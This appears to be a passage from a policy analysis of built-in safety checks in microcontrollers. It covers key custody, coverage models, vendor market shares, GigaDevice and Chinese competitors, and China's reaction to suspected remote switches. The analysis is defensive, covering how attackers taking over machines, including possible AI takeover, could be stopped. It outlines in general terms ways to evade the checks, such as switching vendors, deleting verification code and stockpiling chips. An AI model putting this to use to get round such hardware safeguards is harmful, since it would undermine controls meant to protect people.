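This is DJI's own account. AOPA's *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* reports that the timing led some people to suspect retaliation, since Congress was considering restrictions on DJI's drones. DJI denied it. Whatever the motive, DJI's market position had allowed it to put a safety limit into a large share of the world's small drones, and then to remove it without anyone's permission. Microcontroller vendors would have the same freedom under any voluntary scheme.

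### What made a limit last

| Limit | Legal force | Cost to an ordinary buyer | Whose permission lifted it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | None for private firms | A special chip, and calls open to the police | Nobody's | One product, abandoned by 1996 |
| GPS speed limit | Export controls in several countries | Almost nothing | An export licensing authority | In force in 2022 |
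| DJI no-fly zones | None | Refused flights and waiting for approval | DJI | In the US, warnings only since January 2025 |

The GPS limit is the only one of the three that governments backed with law and the only one that put no burden on ordinary buyers, so these cases can't show which advantage matters more. The cap on motor drives doesn't help, because it also has both advantages.

A check may need both legal force and a product that people have little reason to replace. DJI kept its restrictions for more than eleven years without legal force, but no law stopped the company from ending them when it decided that they were more trouble than they were worth. A law alone would have had difficulty saving Clipper, since anyone with a computer could download an alternative.

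Parts of the proposed check differ a good deal on these conditions. A fixed ceiling on a motor's frequency resembles the GPS limit, provided that legislators set it above what nearly every customer needs. The chip can enforce it alone, without day-to-day approval from anyone. A check that requires a signature before a machine may run is much closer to DJI's unlocking system, because every owner would depend on an approver who might be slow, careless or hostile. The fixed ceiling would be easier to introduce, but it would not prevent harms at normal speeds, such as the virus in the laboratory centrifuge. Preventing those would require someone to give permission and someone to hold the signing key.

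### Who would hold the signing keys

Vendors are the obvious candidates to hold the approval key if the lever is their market share, but a vendor knows nothing about the machine its chip ends up in. It could only approve requests blindly, and its key could open a very large number of machines. The equipment maker knows the machine's safe limits and often controls its secure-boot keys already, but it may go out of business while its products are still running. The plant's operator knows what the machine should be doing on a given day, but in the takeover case the attacker is probably already inside the operator's network. A malicious owner could also sign anything.

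A government agency could refuse a malicious owner, but few foreign buyers would accept a chip that lets another state stop their factories. Clipper's planners tried to make government custody more acceptable by splitting each key between two agencies. Splitting control works better for signatures, because the chip can require approval from several independent parties without any of them having to hand over its key.

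Suppose that in a given year each custodian has a 1% chance of losing its key to a thief and a separate 1% chance of being unable to sign, for instance because it has gone bankrupt. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Arrangement | A thief can approve actions | Nobody can approve actions |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 1% | 1% |
| Two custodians, both must sign | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three custodians, any two must sign | 0.03% | 0.03% |

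The last row comes from the formula $3p^2 - 2p^3$ with $p = 0.01$. Clipper's arrangement, the middle row, is very safe against theft but doubles the risk of a lockout. A lockout would only have inconvenienced the police in 1994, but here it could stop a factory. Two out of three is much better on balance, perhaps with the equipment maker, the operator and an independent safety body as custodians.

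The numbers depend on the custodians being independent, which is hard to guarantee. If all three run the same signing software, one flaw exposes all three, and the check is meant to stop attackers who can find such a flaw. The custodians would need to run different software and preferably be in different countries. If the chip required a signature only when an owner wanted to change a limit, requests would be rare enough for a person to review, so the custodians could also keep their keys offline.

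The arrangement also has to last as long as the machines. The Cyber Resilience Act ties a manufacturer's support duties to the expected life of the product, but a bankrupt manufacturer can't carry them out. A law on action checks would therefore have to name a successor for every custodian.

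## How much equipment a vendor-level check would reach

A check protects only the machines that contain it, even if its keys are well guarded. Its coverage, the share of working equipment that carries it, starts at zero on the day a law takes effect because no machine already in service has it. How much low coverage matters depends on whether the attacker is using somebody else's machine or building one.

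### Takeover and build

In the takeover case, each extra percentage point of coverage reduces the possible harm. An attacker who takes over 10,000 pumps, half of which have the check, can misuse only the other 5,000.

In the build case, average coverage hardly matters, because the builder can choose a chip without the check. Yole Group's *Status of the Microcontroller Industry 2026* (2026) lists sixty microcontroller suppliers, and if 59 of them complied, the builder would buy from the other one. The check gets in the way only if finding that supplier, buying its chip and writing software for it takes more money or work than the builder can manage.

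Some attackers fall between the two cases. A person who buys a finished machine and wants it to do something its check forbids can open it and replace the control board. For a plain motor, this takes little more than buying a different drive, but for a DNA synthesiser it requires rewriting the software that coordinates the valves, heaters and sensors, probably without the original source code. A check in a machine that is hard to copy can therefore slow down its owner even when unchecked chips are widely sold.

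### How coverage builds up

Suppose manufacturers sell $S$ machines every year and each machine lasts exactly $L$ years. The working stock is then $SL$ machines. If $a(u)$ is the share of sales that carries the check $u$ years after the start, coverage after $t$ years is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{SL}\int_0^t S\,a(u)\,du = \bar{a}\,\frac{t}{L}, \qquad t \le L,$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the average compliant share of sales up to then. The formula is this simple because none of the checked machines has worn out yet.

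If equipment lasts 15 years and 80% of sales are compliant throughout, coverage after 10 years is $0.8 \times 10/15$, about 53%. If the compliant share instead falls steadily from 80% to 50% over those 10 years, as customers move to vendors without the check, the average compliant share is 65% and coverage is about 43%.

After 15 years, all the old machines are gone and coverage equals the average compliant share of sales over the previous 15 years, so it cannot exceed 80% if a fifth of sales never comply. In the falling case, if the share then stays at 50%, coverage peaks at 60% in year 15 and falls to 50% by year 25, as machines from the years with higher compliance wear out.

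The result depends heavily on the assumed 15-year life. A 10-year life would give 80% coverage after 10 years, and a 25-year life only 32%. Real machines also don't all fail at the same age. If they failed at random and lasted 15 years on average, coverage after 10 years would be 39%, because some checked machines would break early while some old ones kept running.

Assuming constant sales is a reasonable simplification. The research firm IC Insights forecast shipments of 25.4 billion microcontrollers for 2015 (I-Connect007, *Microcontroller Unit Shipments Surge but Falling Prices Sap Sales Growth*) and counted 30.9 billion in 2021 (Design & Reuse, *Microcontrollers Get a Lift from Automotive After 2021 Rebound*, 2022), which implies growth of about 3% a year. That growth would make the stock slightly younger and raise coverage after 10 years from 53% to 57%.

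Delay would reduce coverage by more than growth would increase it. If equipment makers took two years to design the new chips into their products, coverage 10 years after the law took effect would be 43% instead of 53%. If the law followed the timetable of the Cyber Resilience Act, a proposal at the start of 2027 would lead to a law that applied from spring 2032, so those 10 years would end in 2042.

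### From dollars to chips

The 80% in this calculation is the five leading vendors' share of revenue, and their share of chips is probably smaller. Revenue estimates also differ. *Industry Overview*, a chapter of a draft Hong Kong prospectus that relies on the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, puts the top five at around 70% of world revenue. Yole Group's *Microcontrollers Enter a New Growth Cycle* puts four firms at almost 70% in 2024. It also reports that cars account for few of the microcontrollers sold but the most revenue.

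The prospectus is from CMSemicon, a Shenzhen chip designer that ships far more chips than its revenue would suggest. In 2025 it shipped over 3.3 billion simple 8-bit microcontrollers and about 300 million of the more powerful 32-bit type, according to the papers for its shareholders' meeting, 中微半导's *2025 年年度股东会会议资料* (2026). Its revenue was 1.12 billion yuan (about $157 million), less than 1% of the world microcontroller market.

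CMSemicon's share of the world's units is much larger, though nobody publishes a reliable recent total. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2025* (2025) forecast an average price of $1.01 for 2025. Dividing Omdia's revenue estimate of about $22.1 billion, as heise online reports it, by that price gives about 22 billion chips. *Industry Overview* puts the average price for many global suppliers at around $0.60, which would give 37 billion. CMSemicon's 3.6 billion chips would be 10% to 16% of these totals. If the five leaders had 80% of units, CMSemicon would have between half and four-fifths of the rest, and more than fifty other suppliers would share what was left. The leaders' share of units is therefore probably well below 80%.

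*Industry Overview* gives market shares in China by both revenue and units. It doesn't name the leading firms, but its descriptions fit the same five. In 2024 they took 54.6% of microcontroller revenue in China, and CMSemicon took 1.2%. By units, four of the five had a combined 47.0%, and CMSemicon had 12.6%. Microchip, the fifth, ranked too low to appear in the unit table, so it had at most 8.3%, which puts the five between 47% and 55%. These figures are rough, since CMSemicon paid for the research and the totals in the tables don't quite match their rows.

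| Compliant share of sales | Basis | Coverage after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Five leaders' share of world revenue | 27% | 53% | 80% |
| 70% | Lower estimate of the same share | 23% | 47% | 70% |
| 80%, falling to 50% by year 10 | Customers leave for other vendors | 24% | 43% | 60% |
| 50% | Five leaders' share of units in China | 17% | 33% | 50% |

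Unit figures can also understate protection, because many of the cheapest chips don't control dangerous equipment. About 40% of all microcontrollers went into smartcards in 2018, according to I-Connect007's *MCUs Sales to Reach Record-High Annual Revenues Through 2022*. Nearly 2 billion of the chips CMSemicon shipped in 2025 can be programmed only once, so an attacker can't replace their software remotely, although a connected chip might still obey a harmful command. The established vendors are stronger in industrial control, where buyers pay more for reliability. For motor drives, the compliant share is probably closer to the leaders' share of revenue outside cars, which is very roughly 66% to 76%. If so, coverage would be 44% to 51% after 10 years.

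### Stock, second-hand parts and substitutes

The model assumes, not quite accurately, that every new machine contains a newly sold chip and that every old machine leaves service on time.

Distributors and equipment makers hold stocks of chips, and a law would probably let them use up what they had. If they held six months' supply, coverage after 10 years would fall only from 53% to 51%. But a manufacturer that disliked the check could stockpile chips during the years it takes to pass a law, much as equipment makers already place large final orders when a vendor announces that it will discontinue a part. A million microcontrollers cost about $1 million at TechInsights' average price, and blank chips keep for years in dry storage, so the manufacturer could cheaply put off the change for much of a decade.

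Second-hand equipment has a larger effect. In the model, every machine that retires in the first 15 years was made before the law and lacks the check. If buyers use a fifth of retired machines for another 15 years, the stock is a fifth larger, and coverage after 10 years drops from 53% to 44% because the reused machines all lack the check. Old drives also suit a builder, who can buy one complete with its power chips and working software.

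Counterfeits and compatible copies are harder to count. A counterfeit carries another vendor's markings. Hobbyists who buy cheap development boards advertised with an STMicroelectronics microcontroller often find a copy from another firm instead. A compatible copy is sold under its maker's own name but fits the same circuit board and runs much the same software, so switching to it takes little work.

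Counterfeit chips could mislead a factory in the takeover case, since its records would show that a drive had the check when the chip inside did not. Genuine chips could guard against this by proving their identity with a private key, as some camera batteries do. The factory would have to test the chips in its drives, and a counterfeit that failed the test would still run the motor.

Other types of chip can do a microcontroller's job. A system-on-chip (SoC) combines processors with other large circuits, as in a phone, and *Industry Overview* puts the SoC market at more than eight times the size of the microcontroller market in 2024. The Virginia Tech group's drone monitor ran on a field-programmable gate array, which could produce motor pulses just as well. The labels also overlap. CMSemicon sells a chip for measuring instruments that combines precise analog circuits with a microcontroller,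 and calls it an SoC. A law that applied only to products sold as microcontrollers would encourage vendors to rename them, so the law would have to define chips by what they can do. But a definition covering every chip that can produce six streams of pulses would also cover most phones and computers.

### How many unchecked chips would be left

If the vendors that ignored the check accounted for a fifth of units, they would sell between 4.4 billion and 7.4 billion unchecked chips a year. Excluding smartcards, and assuming they still have their 2018 share, reduces this to between 2.6 billion and 4.4 billion. The true number would probably be higher, because the leaders' share of units is probably below 80%.

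A builder making a thousand drones with five microcontrollers each would need 5,000 chips, or one in every 500,000 of the lowest estimate. They would cost $5,000 at a dollar each, though CMSemicon's average price in 2024 was 0.37 yuan, or about 5 US cents. In a market of 13 billion chips a year, the check would have to be in 99.99996% of them to leave only 5,000 unchecked.

The difficulty of switching vendors protects the established firms but does little to stop someone building a weapon. *Industry Overview* lists the barriers to entering the market, including a lack of software tools and years of testing for car, industrial and medical safety certificates. A legitimate drive manufacturer that changes chips has to repeat some of that work, which slows the fall in the compliant share. A weapon builder doesn't need a certificate and can use any vendor that offers free tools and ready-made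 motor control examples. Large vendors outside the top five, including Texas Instruments, supply both.

Ordinary customers respond to price. Digitimes' *News tagged Cmsemicon* (2026) reports that CMSemicon's price rises early this year gave two Taiwanese vendors, Nuvoton and Holtek, an opening in China. By April, CMSemicon was looking for more manufacturing capacity because tight supply was its main constraint. If all five leading vendors adopted the check when supply was this tight, vendors without it could not immediately serve every customer who wanted to switch. This would delay the shift but probably not prevent it, since mature-node capacity is still expanding.

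### Buying controlled chips anyway

Sanctions on Russia offer the closest test of whether governments can keep ordinary chips from a determined buyer. Since 2022 the United States, the European Union, Japan and their partners have banned exports of a wide range of chips to Russia, and they list processors and controllers among the goods they most want to keep from its arms industry. Investigators who take apart Russian missiles and drones in Ukraine still find Western microcontrollers in them, including parts made after the sanctions began. Many of these chips reach Russia through traders in third countries, who buy them from distributors or other resellers. Vendors often can't trace the chips because a cheap part may change hands several times after it leaves the factory.

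The sanctions have raised Russia's costs and forced its buyers to use intermediaries, but Russia has still obtained enough chips to keep producing weapons in large numbers. A small group would need far fewer chips, and a smaller operation is harder to detect.

Advanced AI chips are harder to smuggle than microcontrollers. Each can cost tens of thousands of dollars, few companies sell them, and a useful cluster needs hundreds or thousands. Even so, American prosecutors have charged several groups with illegally sending Nvidia's chips to China. Microcontrollers are far cheaper and small enough that thousands fit in a shoebox.

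Both examples involve goods that were illegal to ship to the buyer. In the build case, a chip without the check might be legal in the country where its vendor is based, so the builder could order it from a website. Customs officers would then have to distinguish microcontrollers without the check from similar-looking ones with it, or find one already soldered into a toy.

### Where partial coverage helps

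Partial coverage is most useful against an attack that needs many machines at once. The power grid of continental Europe keeps reserves to cope with the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts of supply, and an equally sudden jump in demand would be a similar shock. Suppose an attacker could switch on 5 gigawatts of pumps, chargers and heaters in the same second. If a built-in check refused the command for 53% of that load, the attacker would control only about 2.35 gigawatts, which the reserves could cover. This would prevent a blackout, provided the attacker couldn't find more machines to replace the protected ones.

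Partial coverage is much weaker if the attacker needs only one machine and can choose among several targets. With $n$ equally useful targets, each protected with probability $c$, the chance that at least one is unprotected is

$$1 - c^n.$$

At 53% coverage and five targets, the chance is about 96%. The attacker only has to try each one.

The defender has better odds against an attack that requires several machines in the same plant to fail together. If three drives all have to misbehave and each independently has a 53% chance of carrying the check, the chance that none has it is about 10%. But plants tend to buy matching drives at the same time, so the true chance could be close to 47%.

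A high-risk site can raise its coverage faster than the world average, because its operator can replace every relevant drive in a year or two, or add an external unit that controls the drive's safe torque off inputs. Tegmark and Omohundro say that early work should focus on key components of systems that pose existential risks, and the stock model supports that priority. A government that required the check only in laboratories that handle dangerous viruses could bring coverage there close to 100% while the world average was still below 20%. This would protect the laboratories against takeover regardless of which chips the rest of the market used.

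Partial coverage helps against builders only if the machine is hard to reproduce or they need so many that buying the parts attracts attention. It does almost nothing to stop a person who wants a few drones or a fast motor, since both need only common parts and widely available software.

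## GigaDevice and the other Chinese vendors

GigaDevice, a Beijing company founded in 2005, is the largest microcontroller vendor in mainland China. It began with memory chips and launched its first microcontrollers, the GD32 family, in 2013. A drive manufacturer that disliked a built-in check could order from GigaDevice instead of its usual vendor. How long the compliant share of sales stayed near 80% would depend largely on how fast GigaDevice and its Chinese competitors could win such customers.

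### Eighth in the world with 1.2% of sales

GigaDevice ranked eighth in the world by microcontroller sales in 2024, according to the draft listing document it submitted in Hong Kong in June 2025. The ranking comes from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, which GigaDevice paid 450,000 yuan for market research. The ranking doesn't name the competitors, but their head offices and founding dates make most of them easy to identify.

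| Rank | Vendor | Microcontroller revenue, 2024 | World share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infineon | $3,992 million | 20.2% |
| 2 | Renesas | $3,467 million | 17.5% |
| 3 | STMicroelectronics | $3,338 million | 16.9% |
| 4 | NXP | $3,102 million | 15.7% |
| 5 | Microchip | $2,150 million | 10.9% |
| 6 | Texas Instruments | $1,462 million | 7.4% |
| 7 | A Taiwanese vendor, probably Nuvoton | $289 million | 1.5% |
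| 8 | GigaDevice | $231 million | 1.2% |

Infineon sold 17 times as much as GigaDevice, and even Texas Instruments sold six times as much. Omdia's estimates show the same steep drop after sixth place.

GigaDevice's share changed little in 2025. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* (2026) reports microcontroller revenue of 1.91 billion yuan, up 12.98%. At the exchange rate implied by the 2024 table, that is about $261 million, or 1.2% of the $21.0 billion Frost & Sullivan expected for the whole market. If GigaDevice kept growing at 13% a year until 2029 and the market reached the forecast $29.3 billion, its share would be 1.4%.

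GigaDevice says it lowered prices to gain market share against strong competition. It sold 500 million microcontrollers in 2025, 22% more than the year before, while the average price fell from 4.13 yuan to 3.82 yuan (about 52 US cents). Its gross margin on microcontrollers fell only from 36.7% to 35.8%, so it may have room to cut prices again.

GigaDevice's range is much broader than its market share suggests. It has put 69 series of microcontrollers into mass production, with more than 700 products in total. They use five Arm cores, from the small Cortex-M23 to the fast Cortex-M7, as well as the open RISC-V design. Their manufacturing processes range from 110 to 22 nanometres. Several recent products are for machines with motors, including one series for motor control and humanoid robots and another that connects to EtherCAT, a network that many factory machines use to coordinate their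 movements.

GigaDevice also sells motor driver chips and battery protection chips, two of the places on the power path where a second check might go. It added the battery chips by buying XySemi, a Suzhou firm, at the end of 2024. Someone who wanted to build a battery-powered machine without any checks could therefore buy the microcontroller, motor driver and battery chip from one supplier, which already tests them together.

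But GigaDevice is still weak in industrial chips, the market that matters most for motor drives. It acknowledges in its listing document that "global giants" dominate that market even within China.

### The vendors around it

CMSemicon, the other Chinese vendor with detailed public figures, sells much cheaper microcontrollers. GigaDevice's average price in 2024 was about 11 times CMSemicon's. Together the two shipped about 4.1 billion microcontrollers in 2025, between 11% and 19% of the world's total, but earned less than 2% of the revenue.

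Two more specialised firms show how Chinese vendors can matter without ranking high. Espressif, in Shanghai, makes the ESP32, a microcontroller with built-in Wi-Fi and Bluetooth that is popular in smart-home products and with hobbyists. A research firm might count it as a wireless chip and leave it out of the microcontroller tables. Fortior, in Shenzhen, makes chips for the brushless motors in fans, vacuum cleaners and power tools. It builds much of the motor calculation into dedicated circuits, where a fixed speed limit would be inexpensive to add if a law required one.

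The car market has attracted the most newcomers. ResearchAndMarkets' *Global and China Automotive Microcontroller Unit (MCU) Industry Report 2025* (2025) profiles 21 Chinese vendors of car microcontrollers and six international ones. The top five vendors in TechInsights' car ranking, none of them Chinese, hold 92% of revenue. Even if the 21 Chinese firms held the remaining 8%, they would average less than 0.4% each.

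### How large the combined share could be

There is no reliable published total for all the mainland Chinese vendors, but the 2024 table gives an upper limit on their combined share. The eight firms in the table took 91.2% of world revenue, and GigaDevice was the only one from mainland China. If every smaller vendor were also from mainland China, the combined Chinese share would be 10.0%. The true figure must be lower because the smaller vendors include American, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese firms.

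| Market | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| World revenue, 2024 | 1.2% (GigaDevice alone) | 10% |
| World revenue from car microcontrollers, 2025 | Not known | 8% |
| World units, 2025 | 11% to 19% (GigaDevice and CMSemicon) | Not known |
| Revenue in China, 2024 | 1.2% (CMSemicon alone) | 45% |
| Units in China, 2024 | 12.6% (CMSemicon alone) | 53% |

The upper limits for China come from the CMSemicon prospectus and assume that Chinese vendors sold everything the five leaders didn't. The revenue limit of 45% is almost certainly far too high. Frost & Sullivan estimates that China buys about 40% of the world's chips of all kinds. If it also bought 40% of the microcontrollers, its market would be worth about $7.9 billion. Mainland vendors could then hold at most a quarter of it, even if they had the full 10% of the world market and sold nothing abroad.

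It is unclear how much they sell abroad. In 2025, 30% of GigaDevice's total revenue came from customers registered in mainland China, 47% from customers registered in Hong Kong and 23% from elsewhere, but most of that revenue was from memory chips. About nine-tenths of its sales go through distributors, and a Hong Kong distributor may deliver chips to a factory anywhere. GigaDevice is trying to sell more abroad. It opened an international headquarters in Singapore in June 2025 and a Tokyo office that October. A June 2025 story in DIGITIMES's *News tagged GigaDevice* called Southeast Asia a key battleground for microcontroller makers.

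These limits help to test the pessimistic case in the coverage model, in which the compliant share of sales falls from 80% to 50% over ten years. Vendors without the check would have to gain 30 percentage points. If mainland Chinese vendors started at 10% of revenue and took all of that gain in a market of constant size, their sales would have to quadruple, growing 15% a year. Starting from 5%, they would have to grow 21% a year. GigaDevice grew 13% in 2025 while cutting its prices. The pessimistic case is therefore possible but hard to reach, although the lack of a check would give Chinese vendors a selling point they have never had.

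### Why a different chip can fit the same board

A microcontroller's program controls the surrounding circuits by writing numbers to fixed addresses. On the STM32F103, a widely used STMicroelectronics chip, one such address holds the length of the pulses sent to a motor's first winding. If another vendor's chip has the same settings at the same addresses and gives every pin the same job, a customer can solder it onto the old board and load the old program.

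GigaDevice's early GD32F103 closely follows the STM32F103. Several smaller Chinese vendors, including Geehy and MindMotion, sell chips that fit the same place on the board. For a simple product, an engineer may only need to load the existing program and test it.

Small differences can still cause faults. The GD32F103 can run at 108 MHz, compared with 72 MHz for the STMicroelectronics chip, and reads its stored program differently, so a delay made by counting to a fixed number will last a different length of time. This hardly matters in a toaster, but a motor drive must measure the current in its windings at a precise moment between pulses. Newer GigaDevice chips differ more from their STMicroelectronics counterparts, so customers have to adapt the source code and recompile it. Switching to a RISC-V chip always requires this, because its processor can't run instructions meant for an Arm core.

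If STMicroelectronics added a check, its new chips would no longer have exact copies, at least for a while. The drive's program would rely on a secure part of the chip to verify each authorisation, and an ordinary GigaDevice chip would lack that part. But a drive manufacturer that owns the source code could delete the verification requests in an afternoon. A less scrupulous chip vendor could make even that unnecessary by selling a copy whose secure part accepts every signature. A plant could detect that copy only by testing each chip's identity, as it would for an ordinary counterfeit.

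Someone with a finished drive but no source code would have a harder time switching to a compatible chip. The new chip needs the original program to work, and most manufacturers lock the old one so that nobody can read the program out. Compatibility therefore helps the companies that design equipment much more than the people who buy it.

### What it costs to switch

The money a manufacturer saves by switching has to cover the one-off cost of rewriting and testing. If the one-off cost is $F$, the manufacturer makes $N$ drives a year and each drive saves $s$, the switch pays for itself after

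$$T = \frac{F}{N s}$$

years.

GigaDevice's average price is about 50 cents below the world average that TechInsights forecast for 2025. The two averages cover different mixes of chips, but 50 cents is a reasonable figure for an example. Suppose that adapting a drive's firmware costs $60,000 and testing and certifying the changed drive costs another $60,000. AI coding tools might reduce the firmware cost, so the last column assumes they cut it by three-quarters.

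| Drives made each year | Payback, firmware adapted by hand | Payback with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 24 years | 15 years |
| 100,000 | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1,000,000 | About 3 months | About 2 months |

The costs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A large manufacturer will switch to save a few cents, but a small one won't, even with AI tools, because half the cost of switching is testing, which the tools barely reduce.

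A built-in check could shorten the payback period much more than cheaper programming would. If authorisation requests, delays and support calls cost a small manufacturer $5 per drive, avoiding the check and saving 50 cents per drive would be worth $55,000 a year on 10,000 drives. The payback period would fall from 24 years to 2.2, which is another reason to prefer a fixed speed ceiling.

### Whether AI tools make rewriting cheap

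AI coding tools should be good at adapting firmware to a similar chip. Much of the work is replacing one vendor's commands with another's, and both vendors publish manuals that describe every address and setting. An engineer can also check the new version against the old drive by running both on a bench and comparing their pulses, which is far easier than judging a new program from its description.

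But faults in motor firmware often don't show in the source code. A current reading taken two microseconds late may cause trouble only at high load or when the drive is hot. AI tools can propose a fix, but somebody still has to connect a motor, load it and measure what happens. Few direct measurements exist of how much the tools save on this kind of work, so the three-quarters in the table is a generous guess.

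If a government required the check in laboratories, manufacturers of laboratory machines would have to move their firmware onto a checked chip, and tools that make rewriting firmware cheaper would lower that cost. The same tools would help a weapon builder, who could skip most of the testing. Firmware is nearly all of that builder's cost, so cutting the firmware cost by three-quarters would cut the total by almost as much.

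### What a carmaker wants to know

Established vendors are best protected in the car market. GigaDevice had shipped a total of more than 8 million automotive microcontrollers by the end of 2025. The world produces about 89 million vehicles a year, and if each contains 30 microcontrollers, one year's production needs about 2.7 billion. GigaDevice's total would cover about 0.3% of that.

A chip for cars has to pass a set of stress tests called AEC-Q100. In the main endurance test, the vendor runs 77 chips from each of three production batches at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks, and none may fail. If the true failure rate under these conditions were $p$, all 231 chips would survive with probability $(1-p)^{231}$, which is 10% when $p$ is about 1%. Passing the test therefore shows, with 90% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

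Carmakers need failure rates thousands of times lower, since one car contains dozens of these chips. They get evidence of such low rates from years of use in other cars, a record that Infineon and Renesas have but a newcomer lacks. They also test the complete electronic unit and usually introduce a new part along with a new model, so switching can take several years even when the chip is ready. GigaDevice describes the car market as having "high entry barriers and lengthy R&D cycles".

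GigaDevice has a way into the market for car microcontrollers. It has shipped more than 300 million memory chips for cars, so carmakers and their suppliers already know the company and have approved some of its products. It has also certified its development process to the strictest level of the car industry's safety standard. Its high-performance GD32A7 series entered mass production in 2025, and several car models are already committed to using it.

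Switching to another microcontroller is harder for industrial equipment than for toasters, but easier than for cars. A drive with a certified safety function may use a microcontroller to monitor it, as the Texas Instruments safe torque off design does, and changing that microcontroller means repeating part of the safety assessment. A cheap fan drive with no certified function needs no such review, so the simplest drives would probably be the first to move to chips without built-in checks.

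### The shortage of 2026

Customers who won't switch microcontrollers to save 50 cents will switch when they can't get the ones they use. In September 2026, *STMicro lead times top 1 year, boosting Taiwan chip makers* (Liu, 2026) reported that customers were waiting more than a year for some STMicroelectronics microcontrollers and that industrial types were in severe shortage. Liu attributes the shortage to AI demand crowding out other chips and expects supply to stay tight through 2027. Only a year earlier, according to GigaDevice, microcontroller prices were at the bottom of their cycle.

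A drive can't ship without its microcontroller, so a manufacturer that sells 100,000 drives a year at $300 each loses $2.5 million of sales for every month without chips, about twenty times the total cost of switching in the example above. Liu reports that Taiwanese vendors are gaining. Chinese vendors may be gaining too, though CMSemicon was short of manufacturing capacity in the spring.

GigaDevice's accounts from the last shortage suggest that such gains don't always last. Its microcontroller revenue reached 2.83 billion yuan in 2022, when many customers were still struggling to get chips, and fell to 1.31 billion in 2023. Frost & Sullivan estimates that the world market grew by 3% that year, so GigaDevice's share fell from about 2% to less than 1%. Even after two years of growth, its microcontroller revenue in 2025 was a third below the peak. Part of the drop came from lower prices, as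 Chinese vendors undercut each other, but some customers probably also went back to their old vendors or used up stockpiled chips.

Unlike a shortage, a mandatory check wouldn't end. The 2026 shortage could also make a later check easier to avoid. Manufacturers that can't get a chip often approve a second one for the same board, then buy whichever is available. A company that has already adapted and tested its drive for a GigaDevice chip has done most of the work of switching. If a law introduced the check in 2032, that company could avoid it by ordering the GigaDevice chip instead. To estimate how quickly the compliant share might fall, governments could start by asking drive manufacturers how many alternative chips they have approved since 2026.

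### Whose factories make the chips

GigaDevice owns no fabs. It uses 11 foundries and 26 companies that package and test the finished chips. Its listing document describes its largest suppliers without naming them, but the descriptions leave little doubt about most of them:

| Probable supplier | Based in | Share of GigaDevice's purchases, 2024 | Supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | Shanghai | 25.8% | Wafers |
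| CXMT | Hefei | 19.3% | Wafers, as a memory-chip maker |
| Hua Hong | Shanghai | 13.5% | Wafers |
| Huatian | Gansu | 8.6% | Packaging and testing |
| UMC | Taiwan | 3.0% | Wafers |

These purchases also cover memory chips, so they don't show which foundry makes a particular microcontroller. Excluding purchases from CXMT, which makes memory, GigaDevice bought about 13 times as much from SMIC and Hua Hong as from UMC. A Taiwanese ban on making unchecked microcontrollers would therefore probably disrupt some of GigaDevice's products without stopping the rest.

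Espressif is more exposed because Taiwan's TSMC makes the ESP32. If Taiwan joined a mandate, Espressif would have to move its designs to another foundry and retest them, which could take about a year. Chinese foundries would probably have room. DIGITIMES's *TSMC dominates global foundry rankings while four Chinese players enter top 10* reports on the 2025 ranking by the research firm ChipInsights. Yole Group's *Semiconductor Industry 2025* puts China's foundry capacity at 112% of the chips needed to meet domestic demand for electronics, but only 71% of those its assembly plants use. Both cover chips of every kind, including advanced ones that China still struggles to make.

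American export controls on chipmaking equipment mainly target processes of 16 nanometres and below for processors and similar chips. GigaDevice's most advanced microcontrollers use a 22-nanometre process, so its suppliers could keep making them even if the controls worked perfectly.

GigaDevice wants its main products to have manufacturers both in mainland China and abroad. This would reassure foreign customers who worry about relying on Chinese fabs and give GigaDevice an alternative if either side cut it off. Hua Hong already works with STMicroelectronics on chips for the Chinese market, so it could one day make STMicroelectronics microcontrollers with the safety check and GigaDevice ones without it.

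The processor designs are another possible point of control. Arm, a British company, licenses the Cortex-M cores that GigaDevice and most of the leading vendors use, and the British government could in principle press it to license new cores only to vendors that include the check. But existing licences would be hard to withdraw, and Chinese vendors could replace Arm's designs with RISC-V, which they can use without anyone's permission. GigaDevice has sold RISC-V microcontrollers since 2019 and says it was the first company to mass-produce a general-purpose 32-bit one. Switching would require its customers to recompile their programs and rebuild or replace any libraries that exist only for Arm.

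## How China could respond to a mandatory check

The leading vendors earn a large part of their revenue in China, where no Western government can enforce a check. If Western governments required one, the Chinese response could reduce the vendor concentration that the plan depends on. Chinese buyers would have reason to distrust a chip that a foreign authority can stop, and Beijing would have reason to steer them towards domestic chips. The extra sales would help domestic vendors cut their costs and widen their product ranges. Eventually they would export more, and unchecked chips would reach the countries that had required the check.

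Several disputes since 2025 bear on this chain of events, although none of them involved a microcontroller with a built-in check.

### The H20 and the fear of a remote switch

China could use its existing laws on network security, data security and personal information against a microcontroller with a mandatory check. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track the H20, an AI processor designed to stay within American limits on exports to China, and turn it off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the chip only about two weeks earlier. The regulator acted under those existing laws, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

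The regulator's statement, translated in heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors*, cites American sources and no test of its own. It mentions American lawmakers who want tracking functions in exported chips, and says American AI experts have revealed that "remote shutdown" technology is mature. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) gives as background a bill that Representative Bill Foster proposed in May, which would make Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

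Despite the denial, the Chinese authorities went on to tell companies to hold back from using the H20, according to CISTEC's *米中協議の概要* (2025), a summary of US-China trade talks by a Japanese organisation that advises exporters. The summary also cites reports that Nvidia stopped producing the chip in late August, about a month after the summons.

The buyers themselves may not have minded the suspected remote switch, since the authorities had to tell them to hold back. Beijing also had other motives, including promoting Chinese AI chips and gaining something to bargain with in the trade talks. The episode is therefore good evidence that the Chinese state can use a suspected remote switch as a reason to stop purchases, but weak evidence that customers would leave unprompted.

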